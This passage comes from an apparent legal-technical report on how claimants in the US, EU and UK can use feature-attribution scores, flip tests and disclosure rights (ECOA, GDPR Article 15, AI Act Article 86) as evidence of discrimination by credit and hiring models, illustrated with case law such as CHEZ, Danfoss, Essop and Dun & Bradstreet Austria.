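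*Ricci* creates a legal risk for employers who act on an attribution report. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had done well, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Banks and colleagues apply the case to an employer that retrains its screening model to narrow a racial gap, which a court could also view as discrimination. *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) makes such a lawsuit easier to bring, because the Court held unanimously that claimants from majority groups face no higher burden of proof than other claimants. A white applicant could offer an attribution score showing that the retrained model gave points for being Black.

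Banks and colleagues note that the legal scholar Pauline Kim disagrees that correcting a model this way necessarily classifies anyone by race. They also suggest a narrower reading of *Ricci*, in which it mattered that candidates had spent months studying for an exam that the city then threw out. On that reading, a developer who compares several models and picks the one with the smallest gap before scoring any applicants is legally safer than an employer who reruns last month's applications through a new model.

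## What a claimant must prove in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law does not require a claimant to prove a discriminatory purpose, the proof missing from Derek Mobley's intentional discrimination claims. Once the claimant makes a prima facie case, the burden of proof moves to the respondent (the defendant).

But the claim must fall within the law's scope, which in the EU depends on the attribute. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes the four main directives, which member states must write into national law. They cover race and sex both in employment and in the supply of goods and services, but religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment. A borrower who thinks a bank's model penalised her for her age has no claim under these directives, although national law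 can go further. The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers nine characteristics, most of them in services such as lending as well as in employment.

### Direct discrimination

The EU directives define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparator, so the claimant need not find a real person who was treated better. If the hypothetical lender refused a member of the protected group, the comparator is a non-member with the same debts and payment record.

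An expert should check whether the baseline for the attribution score matches this comparator. On the lender's rewritten card, group membership had an attribution score of 0 for the refused member with a missed payment, measured against a baseline person with a clean record. But the legal comparator also has a missed payment, scores 45 to the member's 55 and gets the loan. With that comparator as the baseline, only group membership differs, so it receives the full 10 points and the calculation becomes a flip test.

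The claimant doesn't have to prove a hostile motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, aged 61, paid 75p, while his wife, also 61, paid nothing. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated, because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

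The council's rule referred to pension age, not sex. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) calls a criterion like this an exact proxy, one that corresponds exactly to a protected attribute. Courts also treat pregnancy as an exact proxy for being female. Removing sex from the inputs therefore does not protect a British employer whose model penalises periods of maternity leave. A positive attribution score for that input would support a direct discrimination claim.

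Most proxies are less exact, like the districts in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six to seven metres up on pylons in districts where most residents were Roma, and below two metres elsewhere. Ms Nikolova, a shopkeeper in one of the mostly Roma districts, could not read her meter. She was not Roma, but the Court held that the law also protects people who suffer from treatment aimed at someone else's ethnic origin. It said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnicity of most residents, and left that question to the Bulgarian court.

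This test concerns the company's reasons, though it does not require hostility. If a trained model penalises a postcode and nobody at the lender considered ethnicity, a European claimant may struggle to bring the case within *CHEZ*, much as an American would struggle to prove purpose. The claimant would usually do better to allege indirect discrimination.

Respondents generally cannot justify direct discrimination, however good their aim, but the Equality Act does let them justify direct age discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore put the rule too broadly when they quote the UK Supreme Court's statement that English law "provides no defence of justification". The Act also lets financial firms use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant and reliable information. An attribution score for age is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than the same score for race. For race, even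 a score in a group's favour is a legal risk for the respondent, because the Supreme Court has held that a policy directly favouring one racial group discriminates against everyone outside it.

### Indirect discrimination and its justification

A claimant alleging indirect discrimination must identify a neutral provision, criterion or practice and show that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. *CHEZ* sets no minimum level of seriousness for that disadvantage. Even if the Bulgarian company had chosen districts only because of meter tampering, its practice would have required justification because it affected Roma residents in considerably greater proportions.

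The claimant does not have to explain why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a skills test required for promotion less often than other candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to prove the reason. A refused borrower could likewise show, without using feature attribution, that a credit model refuses members of their group more often. The Court also said that an employer could defeat an individual's claim by showing that the person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. A lender might use attribution to argue that one applicant was refused because of a recent bankruptcy.

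To justify the practice, the respondent must show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court of Justice accepted in *CHEZ* that preventing fraud and accidents was legitimate. But the company had to prove, not merely assert as common knowledge, that tampering had happened and that a serious risk remained some 25 years later. The Bulgarian court also had to consider whether a less restrictive measure would work, since other electricity companies had reportedly returned their meters to normal height. Even if no alternative worked as well, the harm to residents, most of whom had done nothing wrong, could be disproportionate.

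The Finnish tribunal asked for similar evidence in the Svea Ekonomi case. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but the company had no evidence that statistics about an area revealed anything about one resident's ability to repay, and it had not asked about the applicant's income. Attribution can identify an input that needs this kind of justification but can't supply it, because a high score means that the model relies heavily on the input, not that the input makes its predictions more accurate. To test that, the lender would have to retrain the model without the input and compare the two models' accuracy.

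A respondent may be able to justify only part of a gap. Pamela Enderby, a speech therapist in the British health service, earned £10,106 a year, while a pharmacist at an equivalent level earned £14,106. Almost all speech therapists were women, and most pharmacists were men. In *Dr. Pamela Mary Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the Court of Justice held that if a national court can work out what proportion of the difference comes from market forces, the employer has justified that proportion. If a shortage of pharmacists accounted for £3,000 of the £4,000, the employer would still have to justify the other £1,000.

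Attribution could support a similar division in a lending case. Suppose members of a protected group average 12 more risk points than other applicants on an additive scorecard, with 8 of those points coming from debt and 4 from postcode. A lender that can justify only its use of debt must still justify the 4 points from postcode. Refusals are harder to divide between factors than points or pounds, so the expert should also report how many refusals would become approvals if postcode were removed.

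### How the burden of proof moves

Under the EU directives, the claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that there was discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none. National courts decide whether the facts are sufficient, and *CHEZ* lists several that the Bulgarian court could consider. The company had raised its meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. According to the Bulgarian equality body, the company had blamed tampering mainly on Roma in other cases. The company also produced no evidence of tampering when the court asked, and it treated every resident as a suspect. Together these facts could support a presumption of discrimination, although none of them proves the company's reasons.

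The company would then have to prove that the practice was "not in any way founded on" the districts' ethnic make-up. In *Igen v Wong* (2005), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales similarly required the employer to prove that a protected ground played no part whatsoever in the treatment. American employers have an easier task, because the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant.

A respondent's secrecy can help the claimant. ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991) reports the case usually known as *Danfoss*, in which a Danish employer paid individual supplements using criteria that only it knew, and women earned less on average. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system is wholly lacking in transparency and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that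 its practice is not discriminatory. As the Court later explained in *Enderby*, workers could not otherwise enforce their right to equal pay.

Because an opaque credit or hiring model resembles the Danish pay system, *Danfoss* gives claimants a good argument for shifting the burden of proof without an attribution score. But the Danish women knew their colleagues' average pay, while a refused applicant usually knows only their own result. Grozdanovski (2025), a legal scholar who studies evidence in AI recruitment cases, argues that EU equality law assumes people can tell when they are treated worse. He imagines a bank whose model favours residents of mainly white areas. Even with a list of approved applicants, a refused customer might not realise they should compare applicants by ethnicity.

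The equality directives do not entitle such a customer to the missing information. Galina Meister applied for a job in Germany and met the advertised requirements, but did not get an interview. She suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked whether the company had hired someone else. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know, but that a refusal to give any access to information may help establish a presumption of discrimination. The law firm Thompsons notes in *Selection for interview* that the German court also had to consider the company's admission that her expertise matched the advertisement.

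A claimant benefits from asking for specific information early and keeping the reply, because a lender that refuses to disclose anything about its model is in a worse position than one that provides test results and withholds only its source code. Rights to an explanation under data protection law and the EU's AI Act may give the claimant more information. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let claimants ask for disclosure of evidence.

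In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. The claimant, a Black postman born in Nigeria, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within the company. Royal Mail did not call any of the people who had rejected him as witnesses, but the court held that the tribunal was entitled to draw no inference from their absence. A British claimant with only a long run of automated rejections would face the same difficulty, and an attribution score could supply one of the facts needed.

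### Whether a score can support a presumption

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* that post-hoc methods cannot reliably establish a prima facie case of discrimination in EU law. These methods, which include LIME and SHAP, explain a model after a developer has trained it. The article concludes that they "cannot guarantee the insights they generate".

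El-Sharif's (2022) summary divides direct discrimination into five elements: a protected class, a comparison with a non-protected class, less favourable treatment, the application of a criterion, and that criterion's direct reference to a prohibited ground. In indirect discrimination, the criterion looks neutral and refers to the ground only indirectly. An attribution score helps prove some of these elements much more than others.

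| Element | What an attribution score contributes | What the claimant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protected class | Nothing | Evidence of the attribute, or of harm from treatment aimed at others who have it |
| Comparison | A comparison with the baseline | A comparator in a comparable situation |
| Less favourable treatment | The effect on the model's output | The actual decision, or the outcomes for each group |
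| Criterion | The inputs that moved the output | Proof that the respondent used this model |
| Link to the prohibited ground | A direct link if the attribute or an exact proxy is an input | For other inputs, evidence of how they relate to the group |

Vale and colleagues' main objection, which concerns the third element, is that the test in EU law is whether groups receive equal outcomes, and post-hoc methods do not measure that. El-Sharif distinguishes bias that affects a group's chance of a good result generally from bias that affects only part of the group in certain circumstances. A global score can hide the harm to a small subgroup, such as older women with short credit histories. Vale and colleagues are right, and for indirect discrimination their objection is decisive unless the claimant also has figures on outcomes.

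The technical objections to feature attribution apply to some methods more than others. El-Sharif writes that post-hoc methods build a simple stand-in for the model, which may not match it. That is true of LIME, but an expert can calculate exact Shapley values from the model's own outputs. LIME also samples at random, so its scores can change between runs. Some methods wrongly assume that features are independent, and Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, warn that attribution tools rely on assumptions about data that rarely hold.

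But at this stage a claimant only has to prove facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The Danish women could not identify the criteria behind their pay, and the facts in *CHEZ* were circumstantial. If sex is an input to a hiring model and the expert shows that it lowered a woman's score enough to reject her, a tribunal should have little difficulty presuming direct discrimination. The employer would then have to prove that her sex played no part, despite the expert's evidence that it did.

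The argument of Vale and colleagues works better against respondents than against claimants. An attribution score can be enough to shift the burden of proof but not to discharge it, because the respondent must then prove the absence of discrimination, which El-Sharif concludes these methods cannot faithfully demonstrate. An employer might report a score of zero for ethnicity, for example, but the model could still be using a proxy, or the zero could result from effects that cancel out.

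It is still uncertain how courts will apply this. Sargeant and Magnusson found no reported UK decision on algorithmic discrimination in a setting comparable to the Finnish case, and only a few such judgments anywhere.

### Real and estimated differences in risk

A lender may respond that its model scores a group as riskier because the group really is riskier. Sargeant and Magnusson separate that claim from the possibility that the model is simply wrong. They define the estimation error for person $i$ as

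$$\epsilon_i=\hat{\pi}_i-\pi_i$$

where $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the model's estimate of the probability of default and $\pi_i$ is the true probability. They then propose a standard called conditional estimation parity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_p,x_l]=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_l]$$

Here $x_p$ is the protected attribute and $x_l$ stands for legitimate features such as income and debt. The equation requires the average error to be the same across protected groups for people with the same legitimate features.

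Suppose men and women with identical finances both have a true default risk of 10 per cent, but the model predicts 14 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women. Its error is 4 percentage points for men and 0 for women, so it fails the standard. If men's true risk were 14 per cent, the same predictions would meet the standard. Sex could have an attribution score of 4 percentage points in both cases, because the score describes only the model's predictions. An expert would need evidence about actual repayment to tell the cases apart.

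Whether a difference between groups is real matters much less for direct discrimination than for indirect discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the rule that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate actuarial data. Insurers then had to look for information that was closer to the actual risk and was not a protected characteristic. For indirect discrimination, a real difference can help the respondent justify its practice. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of postcodes, which help a home insurer assess flood risk but should not predict merit in a university application.

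Their standard is hard to apply because nobody observes a person's true probability of default, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Their account of the Finnish case also mixes statistics with law. They treat sex as absent from the true model of default because the law forbids its use in financial services, but a legal ban does not change how often men default. It is clearer to say that the difference in default rates may be real but the lender is still forbidden to use it.

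Sargeant and Magnusson are more persuasive on causation. Much of the research on causal fairness is about what causes the outcome that a model predicts, such as default, whereas a court asks what caused the decision. In direct discrimination, the protected attribute must cause the treatment, and in indirect discrimination, the practice must cause the disadvantage. A lender's use of sex can therefore cause a refusal even if sex does not cause anyone to default. Conversely, the Supreme Court said in *Essop* that "a correlation is not the same as a causal link". British courts nevertheless apply causation flexibly when they examine complicated human decisions.

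They also point out that a protected attribute can affect a decision without affecting the model's prediction. Suppose the hypothetical lender removes the 10 points for group membership but starts refusing members at 40 points or more and everyone else at 50 or more. A member with one missed payment scores 45 and is refused, while a non-member with the same score gets the loan. Group membership has an attribution of 0 for the risk score, even though it determined which of the two got the loan.

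### The same score without an intent requirement

The European rule makes less difference when the protected attribute is an input, because American claimants can already rely on *Manhart*, the pension case. The European claimant's advantage then comes mainly from the shifting burden of proof.

When the protected attribute is not an input, claimants benefit more from not having to prove intent, but they need different evidence. A European claimant in Mobley's position could allege indirect discrimination without any facts about intent. But neither his college nor his graduation year is an exact proxy for a protected attribute, so the claimant would need evidence that the tools disadvantaged a protected group. A high attribution score for graduation year would not replace the missing figures on outcomes for that group.

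US and European law on credit discrimination have differed more since July 2026, when the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. If a lender relies on a racially skewed input, an American borrower may now have to connect the attribution score to the lender's intentions, while a European borrower can combine the score with a difference in refusal rates and require the lender to justify the input.

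The deployer's beliefs also matter less than in the United States. Suppose a British employer rejected a woman because a vendor's tool deducted points for her sex. Unlike some American employers, it could not defend itself by showing that it honestly believed the vendor's assurance that the tool ignored sex.

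## Obtaining the model, the data and an explanation

The Finnish tribunal could read Svea Ekonomi's points table, and the iTutorGroup applicant could test the software by applying twice. Most claimants have neither option. The deployer or its vendor holds the model, and the claimant starts with a refusal and perhaps a short list of reasons. An expert can't compute attribution scores until someone hands over the model or lets the expert run it.

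### What an expert needs

The expert first needs the version of the model that made the disputed decision, because companies retrain their models and a new version may treat the same applicant differently. If the hypothetical lender has since dropped the 10 points for group membership from its scorecard, an expert who tests the current scorecard will correctly get an attribution score of 0 and see no change in the flip test, but those results would be wrong for the scorecard used in the refusal.

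An expert also needs the inputs as the model received them and the preprocessing code, which turns an application into those inputs. Suppose the lender's software treats a blank payment history as a missed payment. An applicant who has never borrowed would then get 45 risk points for a missed payment. If recent immigrants leave that field blank more often than other people, the preprocessing creates a gap between the groups, and an expert who starts from the processed inputs won't see where it came from.

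The expert also needs the threshold and any rules that the lender applies outside the model. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study for the research organisation FinRegLab, gives the example of a lender that refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on file. An attribution score for the model would not reveal that rule. Decision logs should show which version of the model ran, what score it returned and whether an employee changed the result.

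Data on protected attributes can be the hardest to get. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders from asking about race, sex, religion or national origin, with exceptions such as mortgages, so a credit-card company may truthfully say it has no such data. The expert then has to estimate race, typically from surnames and addresses, and the errors carry over into every later calculation. The missing ages in *Mobley* caused a similar problem.

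In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets companies process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to look for bias. A deployer that has not done so will have no results to disclose.

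### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an expert can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Compare refusal rates between groups, if the groups are known | The model's scores, and the inputs behind them |
| Logged inputs and scores | Fit a stand-in model and compute attribution scores for it | Proof that the real model works the same way |
| Queries to the model | Run flip tests, LIME and SHAP with a baseline of the expert's choice | Inputs that the system adds without the expert's knowledge |
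| Full trees or weights | Compute scores faster, and check which inputs the model can use | The developer's reasons for including an input |
| Code, training data and design documents | Retrain the model without an input, check the preprocessing, and see which alternatives the developer rejected | Motives that nobody wrote down |

A flip test takes only two queries. Exact Shapley values can take far more, because the formula uses the model's output for every subset of features. Comparing one applicant with one baseline person takes 2³ = 8 queries for the scorecard's three features and more than a million for a model with 20. Experts can avoid running every query by sampling the subsets, which gives approximate scores, or by getting the full model. If they have the full model and it is a tree model, software can calculate the scores without running every combination. A request for query access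 should state how many queries the expert needs, since a vendor's ordinary limits could allow a flip test but rule out an attribution score.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list seven kinds of access (models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure) and argue that one can often replace another. A vendor that won't release its weights might allow queries and provide user logs and enough computing power for systematic tests. This is a useful basis for negotiation, but a claimant alleging disparate treatment should be careful about trading away the documentation, because queries can show that graduation year lowers a score but not why somebody chose to include it.

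### Discovery and trade secrets

In American federal courts, discovery is the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows discovery of material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. In judging proportionality, courts weigh the parties' relative access to the information, which favours a claimant facing an opaque model. Trade secrecy alone does not defeat a request. The court can issue a protective order that, for example, lets only lawyers and outside experts examine the model, on a computer the company controls.

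In practice, claimants often get stuck earlier. Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for a Catch-22 in which the company doesn't have to provide information about its system until the claimant justifies the request, but the claimant can't justify it without such information.

Companies often argue that a description of the method is enough. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, partly because articles and patents already described its method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted access to the same program's code, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies. The defence also pointed to an audit of a similar program, which had uncovered a design choice that was not apparent from the documentation.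 Researchers later found that this choice led the program to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings with a dispute over source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Vendors will cite those rulings, although they concerned scientific evidence in criminal trials. A discrimination claimant can also make a less sensitive request, to run the model without seeing its code, because attribution scores can be computed that way.

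A defendant may also object that people, not software, made the decisions. Two Black homeowners sued State Farm under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that it scrutinised Black customers' insurance claims more heavily. The insurer admitted using "almost two dozen" automated or rules-based tools but said that employees handled each claim individually. A plaintiff's natural response is to use logs to check how often employees followed a tool's recommendation. If they did so 98 times out of 100, their discretion explains very little of the outcomes.

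Cost is easier to deal with because courts can start with a sample. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment discrimination case, the relevant emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The judge ordered UBS to restore a few tapes first, to see whether they held anything useful, and later made the claimant pay part of the cost of restoring the rest. A court could similarly order a lender to produce 5,000 scored applications before deciding whether to order all of them.

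An expert who works on the other side's computers can lose that work. In the *New York Times* copyright case, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines to search its training data. After the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. An expert who tests a model this way should negotiate the right to keep a separate record of every query and output.

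### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. In the first step, the judge compares what each side has, and refuses the request if the claimant can already prove the case or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has. This step is stricter than Rule 26, which doesn't require a claimant to show that the case would fail without the evidence. It also requires the judge to predict what the evidence will prove before anyone has examined it.

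The second step compares the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. With $B$ for the benefit to the claimant and $R$ for the risk to the company, the test favours the request if

$$\frac{B_{\text{requested}}}{R_{\text{requested}}}\ \ge\ \frac{B_{\text{minimum}}}{R_{\text{minimum}}}$$

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to recreate that access independently. The risk is the company's possible loss, adjusted for its likelihood. In the third step, the company can propose an alternative, such as a secure testing environment, provided it is as useful to the claimant and doesn't lower the ratio.

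In their hiring example, an applicant has noticed a systematic imbalance in who gets hired and knows that the employer uses an automated ranking system. The applicant would need at least enough information and access to reproduce that imbalance. They suggest query access, information on how the employer uses the system, such as the prompt it enters, and possibly a deanonymised sample of applications, since the expert needs some way to establish who belongs to which group. With these, an expert could run flip tests and compute attribution scores.

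The example fits a disparate impact claim. A disparate treatment claim also requires proof of purpose, so the minimum should include design documents and internal messages. A claimant who can plausibly allege both theories has a better argument for obtaining both kinds of evidence.

The figures in the ratio are likely to cause trouble. Suppose query access is worth $50,000 to the claimant and has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a trade secret worth $2 million. The risk is $10,000 and the ratio is 5. Access to the full weights is worth $120,000 but has a 3 per cent chance of exposing the secret, so the risk is $60,000, the ratio is 2 and the request fails. A protective order that cut the chance to 1 per cent would raise the ratio to 6, and the request would pass. But if the judge assumed the order also made query access safer, the request might fail again. Cen and colleagues leave that point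 open. Nobody can measure the chance of a leak to within a percentage point, so the test is more useful to a judge as a list of questions than as a calculation.

### Preserving the evidence

None of this helps if the evidence no longer exists. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a challenge to an immigration refusal, the authorities had used software that showed officers applicants' details in spreadsheets, and they deleted the spreadsheets daily. An American company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. But under Rule 37(e), a court can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Overwriting a model during routine retraining probably doesn't meet that standard. A claimant's lawyer should therefore write to the company early and name the model version, logs and threshold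 to be preserved, because the company will then find it harder to describe deleting them as routine.

The deployer may have no copy of the model, so whoever seeks it needs to send a separate letter and, later, a subpoena to any vendor that isn't a party to the case. Courts protect nonparties from such demands more than they protect defendants.

British courts and tribunals can order parties to disclose relevant documents, but many continental systems have nothing as broad as American discovery. European claimants therefore depend more on their rights to information outside court.

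### The reasons an American lender must give

An applicant who is refused credit in the United States can get some information without suing. ECOA entitles the applicant to specific reasons for the refusal, and Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

Official guidance discourages lenders from listing more than four reasons, as Blattner and Spiess explain, and does not require a particular method for finding them. The lender may in effect choose the baseline, since it may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, with the average applicant, or in another way that gives substantially similar results.

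CFPB Circular 2022-03 stated that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, so a lender that can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal can't lawfully use the model to make it. It also reminded lenders that explain their models with approximations to "validate the accuracy" of the method. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

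According to *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as part of a group of 67 documents. NCLC (2025) points out that the CFPB objected to issuing guidance in general and did not criticise the reasoning in any particular document. The withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or its official interpretations. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the effects test but did not repeal the duty to give reasons.

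NCLC advises consumer lawyers to keep using the circulars' arguments, because a court can find them persuasive whether or not the CFPB still endorses them. Lenders can fairly reply that it no longer does. But the central point depends little on the circulars, since neither ECOA nor Regulation B exempts complicated models.

Regulation B also generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. ECOA gives the applicant five years to sue, so someone who waits three years may find that the lender has lawfully deleted the file.

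No comparable federal rule makes employers explain why a screening tool rejected an applicant, but some local rules produce useful records. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of an annual bias audit. The summary shows how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, or how often it gives them high scores. The summary can be evidence of a gap between groups, but it doesn't cover age or disability and may rely on data from other employers.

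Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The rule does not itself entitle applicants to the data, but it makes the data more likely to exist when a court orders disclosure.

### Explanation rights in Europe

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data without explaining why they want it. An expert can use the copy to find the person's input values. If the organisation made a fully automated decision that significantly affected the person, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

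In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice decided in February 2025 how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually used to turn her data into the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

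That suggestion resembles a flip test, but the company decides which facts to vary. A lender might tell a woman that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more income, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she had been a man. She should therefore ask which of her personal data the system used and, if sex is among them, what difference it made.

The Court also ruled that a company relying on trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant can see. National law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved. This helps claimants, but the explanation still covers only the applicant's data and doesn't show how the system treated anyone else.

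Companies sometimes avoid the rule by pointing to an employee who approved the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The UK has kept a similar right of access in its data protection law, but neither ruling binds British courts.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has significant adverse effects on someone. Cobalt, a law firm, gives recruitment and creditworthiness assessment as examples from that list. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this duty falls on the deployer, not the company that built the system.

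The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act already applies. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. A claimant can answer that the legislature listed the provisions it was postponing and did not include Article 86. The claimant's reading fits the wording better but is still disputable. Even if claimants are right, they may get thin explanations for now, because the vendor's duty to give deployers instructions on interpreting the system is also postponed.

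| Rule | What it produces | What a discrimination claimant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Usually up to four principal reasons for a refusal | The model, the threshold and other applicants' results |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The applicant's own data and an explanation of how an automated system used them | Comparisons between groups |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Comparisons between groups, and certainty before December 2027 |
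| New York City audit law | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Any account of which inputs caused a gap |

### Why a stated reason does not prove how a model treated a group

A lender can give an accurate reason and still have discriminated. When the lender with the original scorecard refuses a group member who has one missed payment, the notice might accurately list the missed payment as the main reason. A non-member with the same record gets the loan and receives no notice, so the discrimination shows up only when somebody compares the two applicants.

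A reason that looks suspicious may be harmless. If a notice cites a short time at the current address, the applicant may suspect that the lender is penalising immigrants. An expert would need data on other applicants to find out whether immigrants have shorter address histories and whether the model refuses them more often. Notices are more useful as leads than as proof, because they show which inputs to request and test. A lender also damages its credibility if it gives one reason in the notice and another in court.

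Translating a model's output into a notice also loses detail. Lenders usually map individual features to broader "reason codes", and Blattner and Spiess ask how much information remains when a lender reduces hundreds or thousands of features to four codes.

The 2023 tests are now mainly of historical interest, because they covered the tools of that time and credit records from 2009 to 2017. They are still useful for separating the question of whether a tool finds features related to a refusal from the question of whether those features explain a difference between groups. For the first question, tools from several companies and some open-source tools each named four features behind the prediction for each of 3,000 applicants a model had rejected. One test looked for another applicant with similar values on those features. If the tool had chosen the right features, the model should usually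 have rejected that person too.

Complex models would have accepted, on average, only 4 per cent of the similar applicants when the tool had picked the features with the largest positive SHAP scores. For tools based on LIME, the figure was 28 per cent, not much better than the 33 per cent for features picked at random.

A second test changed the four features, mostly in the applicant's favour. Even with the better SHAP tools, only about 13 per cent of the rejections became approvals, compared with 2 per cent when random features were changed. Four reasons may therefore be relevant to a refusal but not enough to explain it.

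The tools also disagreed with one another. On complex models, any two of the better SHAP tools agreed on fewer than two of four features on average. Agreement rose to 2.25 out of four when the researchers grouped related features, such as different measures of late payment. They could compare the tools only with one another and with random or closely related features, since nobody knew the true reasons. They also didn't test the translation into reason codes.

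The study used separate tests to examine differences between groups, and no tool did best at every task. Validating a lender's reasons for refusal therefore does not show that its model treats groups equally.

### When the deployer chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection. Developers who use SHAP to debug a model want to find problems, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue has an interest in not finding them. The bank doesn't need to lie, because it can choose among several defensible methods, settings and baselines, each of which may give a different answer.

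One study compared four methods for explaining the same model's prediction of one person's income. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE attributed the most to capital gains. In an age discrimination case, the choice of method could therefore decide whether the report looked incriminating. On a medical dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. A company choosing between equally accurate models could therefore pick the one with the more convenient explanations.

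The choice of baseline gives the company just as much influence over the explanation. On the scorecard, the refused member with high debt has an attribution score of 10 for group membership when the baseline is a non-member. If the lender instead uses a group member with low debt and a clean record as the baseline, debt still gets 50 points but group membership gets 0, because both people are members. Both calculations are correct. Bordt and colleagues got a similar result with artificial data, where changing the reference population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

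Explanations of the form "you would have been approved if...", which the Court of Justice later suggested might be enough, leave the same freedom to choose among explanations. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person.

They conclude that an outside examiner who can query the model should ignore the deployer's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for a claimant with query access. But their strongest criticism is of explanations that the deployer supplies, and a claimant's expert can choose the method and baseline independently. The claimant's expert also has an interest in the result, but a court can reduce this problem by making both experts state their methods before they run the model, or by appointing a neutral expert.

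They also go too far in saying that explanations become useless once the examiner has query access. A model may have hundreds of inputs, and an expert can't test every combination of changes. Attribution scores can help narrow the search, after which the expert tests the suspicious inputs directly. The FinRegLab results support this limited use, since the better tools clearly outperformed random selection.

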